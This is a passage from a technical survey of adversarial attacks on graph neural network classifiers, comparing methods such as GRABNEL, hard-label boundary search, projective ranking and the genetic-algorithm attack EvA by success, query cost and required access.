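In another whole-graph experiment, Wan and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels a Twitter rumour as true, false or mixed based on the accounts that spread it. The attacker could not alter existing accounts or tweets, but could add up to 5% more accounts and connect them by replies or retweets. GRABNEL reduced the classifier's effectiveness by about a third. The new accounts almost never connected to the original tweet and usually attached to the edge of the discussion. Random search also did reasonably well, because most discussions were small enough to search almost completely.

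### Searching with labels alone

RL-S2V can work with labels, but it has to learn a strategy first. In *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attack each whole graph directly. Their method gives every node pair a number between 0 and 1 and flips the pairs whose number is at least 0.5.

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can still locate the boundary between two classes. The attacker finds a set of changes that alters the prediction, then uses binary search to find where the label switches between the original graph and the changed one. The attacker tries to minimise the distance from the original graph to that point, and tests small random changes of direction to learn which way to move. Each test takes one query, because the attacker only needs to know whether the change shortens the distance.

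Minimizing distance alone does not always minimize the number of flips. With two node pairs, the values (0.61, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.5) are about equally far from the original graph, but the first requires one flip and the second requires two. Mu and colleagues therefore use an objective that depends on both direction and distance.

On NCI1, a data set of molecules, the attack succeeded on about 92% of test graphs at a 10% budget, compared with about 75% for RL-S2V, and changed 4.33 edges on average. On IMDB, using one query per direction cut the number of queries to 13.9% of what the attack otherwise needed. Mu and colleagues describe the budget as a share of the graph's edges, but their formula divides by the number of node pairs. For an 18-atom molecule with 20 bonds, a 10% budget would allow two edge changes under the description and 15 under the formula. The average of 4.33 is therefore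 a better guide to the size of the attacks than the budget.

### Ranking edges once for every budget

RL-S2V learns its strategy for a fixed number of flips and must be retrained when the budget changes. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks*, avoid this by ranking every edge an attacker could add to a graph. A small neural network scores each missing edge from the vectors of its two end nodes. During training, the attack adds all these edges at once with fractional weights and adjusts the scores to make the original class less likely. An attacker with a budget of k then adds the k edges with the highest scores.

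This requires more access than ordinary queries provide. The attacker needs the classifier's node vectors and, during training, its class probabilities.

The method was trained with a budget of one added edge and still worked with two and three. With three, it reduced a graph convolutional network's accuracy on ENZYMES from 69.2% to 42.9%. RL-S2V reduced it only to 55.4%, a weaker attack than adding edges at random, which reduced it to 51.2%. On Mutagenicity, another set of molecules, GradArgmax was the strongest attack at this budget, reducing accuracy to 45.5%, compared with 53.6% for the ranking. But GradArgmax had no effect on graph attention networks, because the gradients for missing edges were zero.

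These results also weaken the evidence that RL-S2V's learned strategy transfers to new graphs. On ENZYMES graphs that it had not seen during training, three edges chosen by the strategy left accuracy at 61.7%, while three random edges left it at 54.3%. RL-S2V's success on the connected-components task may be partly due to the artificial task or the budget of one edge.

A fixed ranking assumes that the best two-flip attack contains the best one-flip attack. This assumption fails in the subset-sum example, where the best single deletion is not part of the only successful attack.

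### EvA

Gradient attacks overtook the early genetic algorithm, at least for node classification. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvA* that the algorithm's design was at fault, rather than genetic search itself. Their improved version reduces accuracy by about 11 percentage points more, on average, than the best earlier attack. All their experiments are on node classification, and most attack many nodes at once.

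EvA represents an attack as a list of numbers, each standing for one node pair to flip. The length of the list is the global budget, so no attack can exceed it. For the ring, the ten pairs could be numbered 1 to 10 in the order 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–4, 3–5, 4–5. The list [2, 5] then adds chord 1–3 and deletes edge 2–3. A list may repeat a number, in which case the attack uses fewer flips.

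This format saves a great deal of memory because the lists grow in proportion to the budget and the population size, not with the square of the number of nodes. For PubMed, a population of 1,024 attacks with a budget of 100 flips takes 102,400 entries as lists, compared with about 199 billion as full tables.

Each round of the search has four parts.

1. Evaluate every list by applying its flips and running the classifier. To save time, EvA places many changed graphs side by side as one large graph and classifies them in a single pass.
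2. Keep the best lists, and choose parents by tournament. In the main experiments, each tournament draws two lists at random and the better one becomes a parent.
3. Cut two parents at the same random positions and join alternating pieces. Cutting [2, 5] and [1, 9] in the middle gives [2, 9], which adds chords 1–3 and 3–5 to the ring and changes the prediction, although neither parent does.
4. Replace each number with a new one with a probability of 1%.

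When EvA mutates a graph, at least one end of each new node pair must be a target node, since distant flips cannot affect the predictions. EvA stops choosing a target node as the required end once the classifier gets it wrong, because further changes there gain nothing. On large networks, it splits the target nodes into groups and attacks the groups one after another, starting each attack from the graph that the last one produced.

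The fitness measure is the classifier's accuracy on the target nodes. A gradient attack cannot use this measure, because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. On CoraML, a citation network, with a budget of 5% of the edges at the target nodes, the two main changes had the following effects on a graph convolutional network.

| Version of the genetic algorithm | Accuracy after attack |
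|---|---|
| Cross-entropy as fitness, mutation anywhere | 78.9% |
| Cross-entropy as fitness, targeted mutation | 72.5% |
| Accuracy as fitness, mutation anywhere | 54.0% |
| Accuracy as fitness, targeted mutation (EvA) | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the fitness measure. Cross-entropy wastes flips when many nodes share a budget, as Geisler and colleagues had found for gradient attacks.

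An attack that doesn't need derivatives can also pursue other goals. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to reduce the number of nodes that randomised smoothing can certify. The smoothed classifier's accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

With its standard settings, a population of 1,024 and 500 rounds, EvA evaluates about 512,000 changed graphs per attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many runs of the classifier may be unrealistic for some attackers. EvA is therefore better suited to a developer testing a model than to an outsider who pays for each query.

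### How far gradient attacks were from the optimum

EvA's results give a lower bound on how much earlier gradient attacks missed. The table compares EvA with PR-BCD, the gradient attack that searches in blocks, on the same network. The network's accuracy without an attack was 81.1%.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 13.5 |
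| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 16.5 |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 11.8 |

At a budget of 10%, PR-BCD alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 16.5 percentage points.

Lack of computing time does not explain the gap. Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased PR-BCD's block size from 500 to 4 million pairs and gave it more steps, with no noticeable benefit, while EvA kept improving with a larger population. They suggest that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima. They also found many cases in which two flips that should each help on their own weakened the attack when combined. This fits their results for attacks on one node at a time, where PR-BCD was better with a single flip, which has no other flip to interact with, and EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 CoraML nodes and EvA on two.

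The size of the gap varied. On a citation network with 169,000 nodes, at a budget of 1%, EvA without splitting left accuracy at 66.9%, slightly worse for the attacker than PR-BCD's 66.3%. Splitting the targets into groups lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1%. It also improved PR-BCD considerably, though EvA stayed ahead, so some of EvA's advantage on large networks comes from splitting the targets rather than from genetic search.

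The 11-point figure is at best weak evidence about attacks on whole graphs. An attack on one graph has only one prediction to change, so accuracy is either 0 or 1 and cannot guide the search. Akhondzadeh and colleagues had the same problem with single target nodes and used a margin-based loss instead, which requires scores. On whole graphs, EvA would therefore lose its most valuable improvement and its ability to work from labels alone. It also could not split the targets into groups.

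The direct evidence on whole graphs is mixed. Wan and colleagues tested a simple greedy gradient attack, not PR-BCD. On PROTEINS, it left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than GRABNEL did, and even random search beat it. But on IMDB-M, it was stronger than GRABNEL by six points. The more careful gradient attacks that Foth and colleagues ran on graph transformers usually did better than random search. Gradient attacks on whole graphs can therefore fall far short of the strongest possible attack, but the size of the gap varies. For small graphs, an exact verifier such as Roblight could measure it directly.

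### Access, queries and budgets

The methods make such different demands that a ranking by success rate alone would be misleading.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Queries | Budget in the tests | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Scores | About 1,000 per graph | One edit | Whole graphs and single nodes |
| RL-S2V | Labels | Many during learning, none for new graphs | One edit | Whole graphs and single nodes |
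| GRABNEL | Scores | 40 per permitted flip, at most 20,000 | Usually up to 3% of the squared number of nodes | Whole graphs |
| Boundary search | Labels | One per change of direction, plus binary searches | Up to 20% of node pairs | Whole graphs |
| Projective ranking | Node vectors, and probabilities during training | Repeated access during training | One to three added edges | Whole graphs |
| EvA | Labels for many nodes at once, scores for one | About 512,000 evaluations | 1% to 20% of the edges at the target nodes | Single nodes |

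GRABNEL has the strongest evidence on whole graphs for an outsider who sees scores and pays for each query. When the outsider sees only labels, the boundary search did better than RL-S2V on NCI1, but RL-S2V may be cheaper for an attacker who wants to target thousands of similar graphs and can afford the learning phase. A developer testing a small classifier at a budget of one or two flips needs none of these methods, because submitting every admissible graph takes seconds and gives an exact answer.
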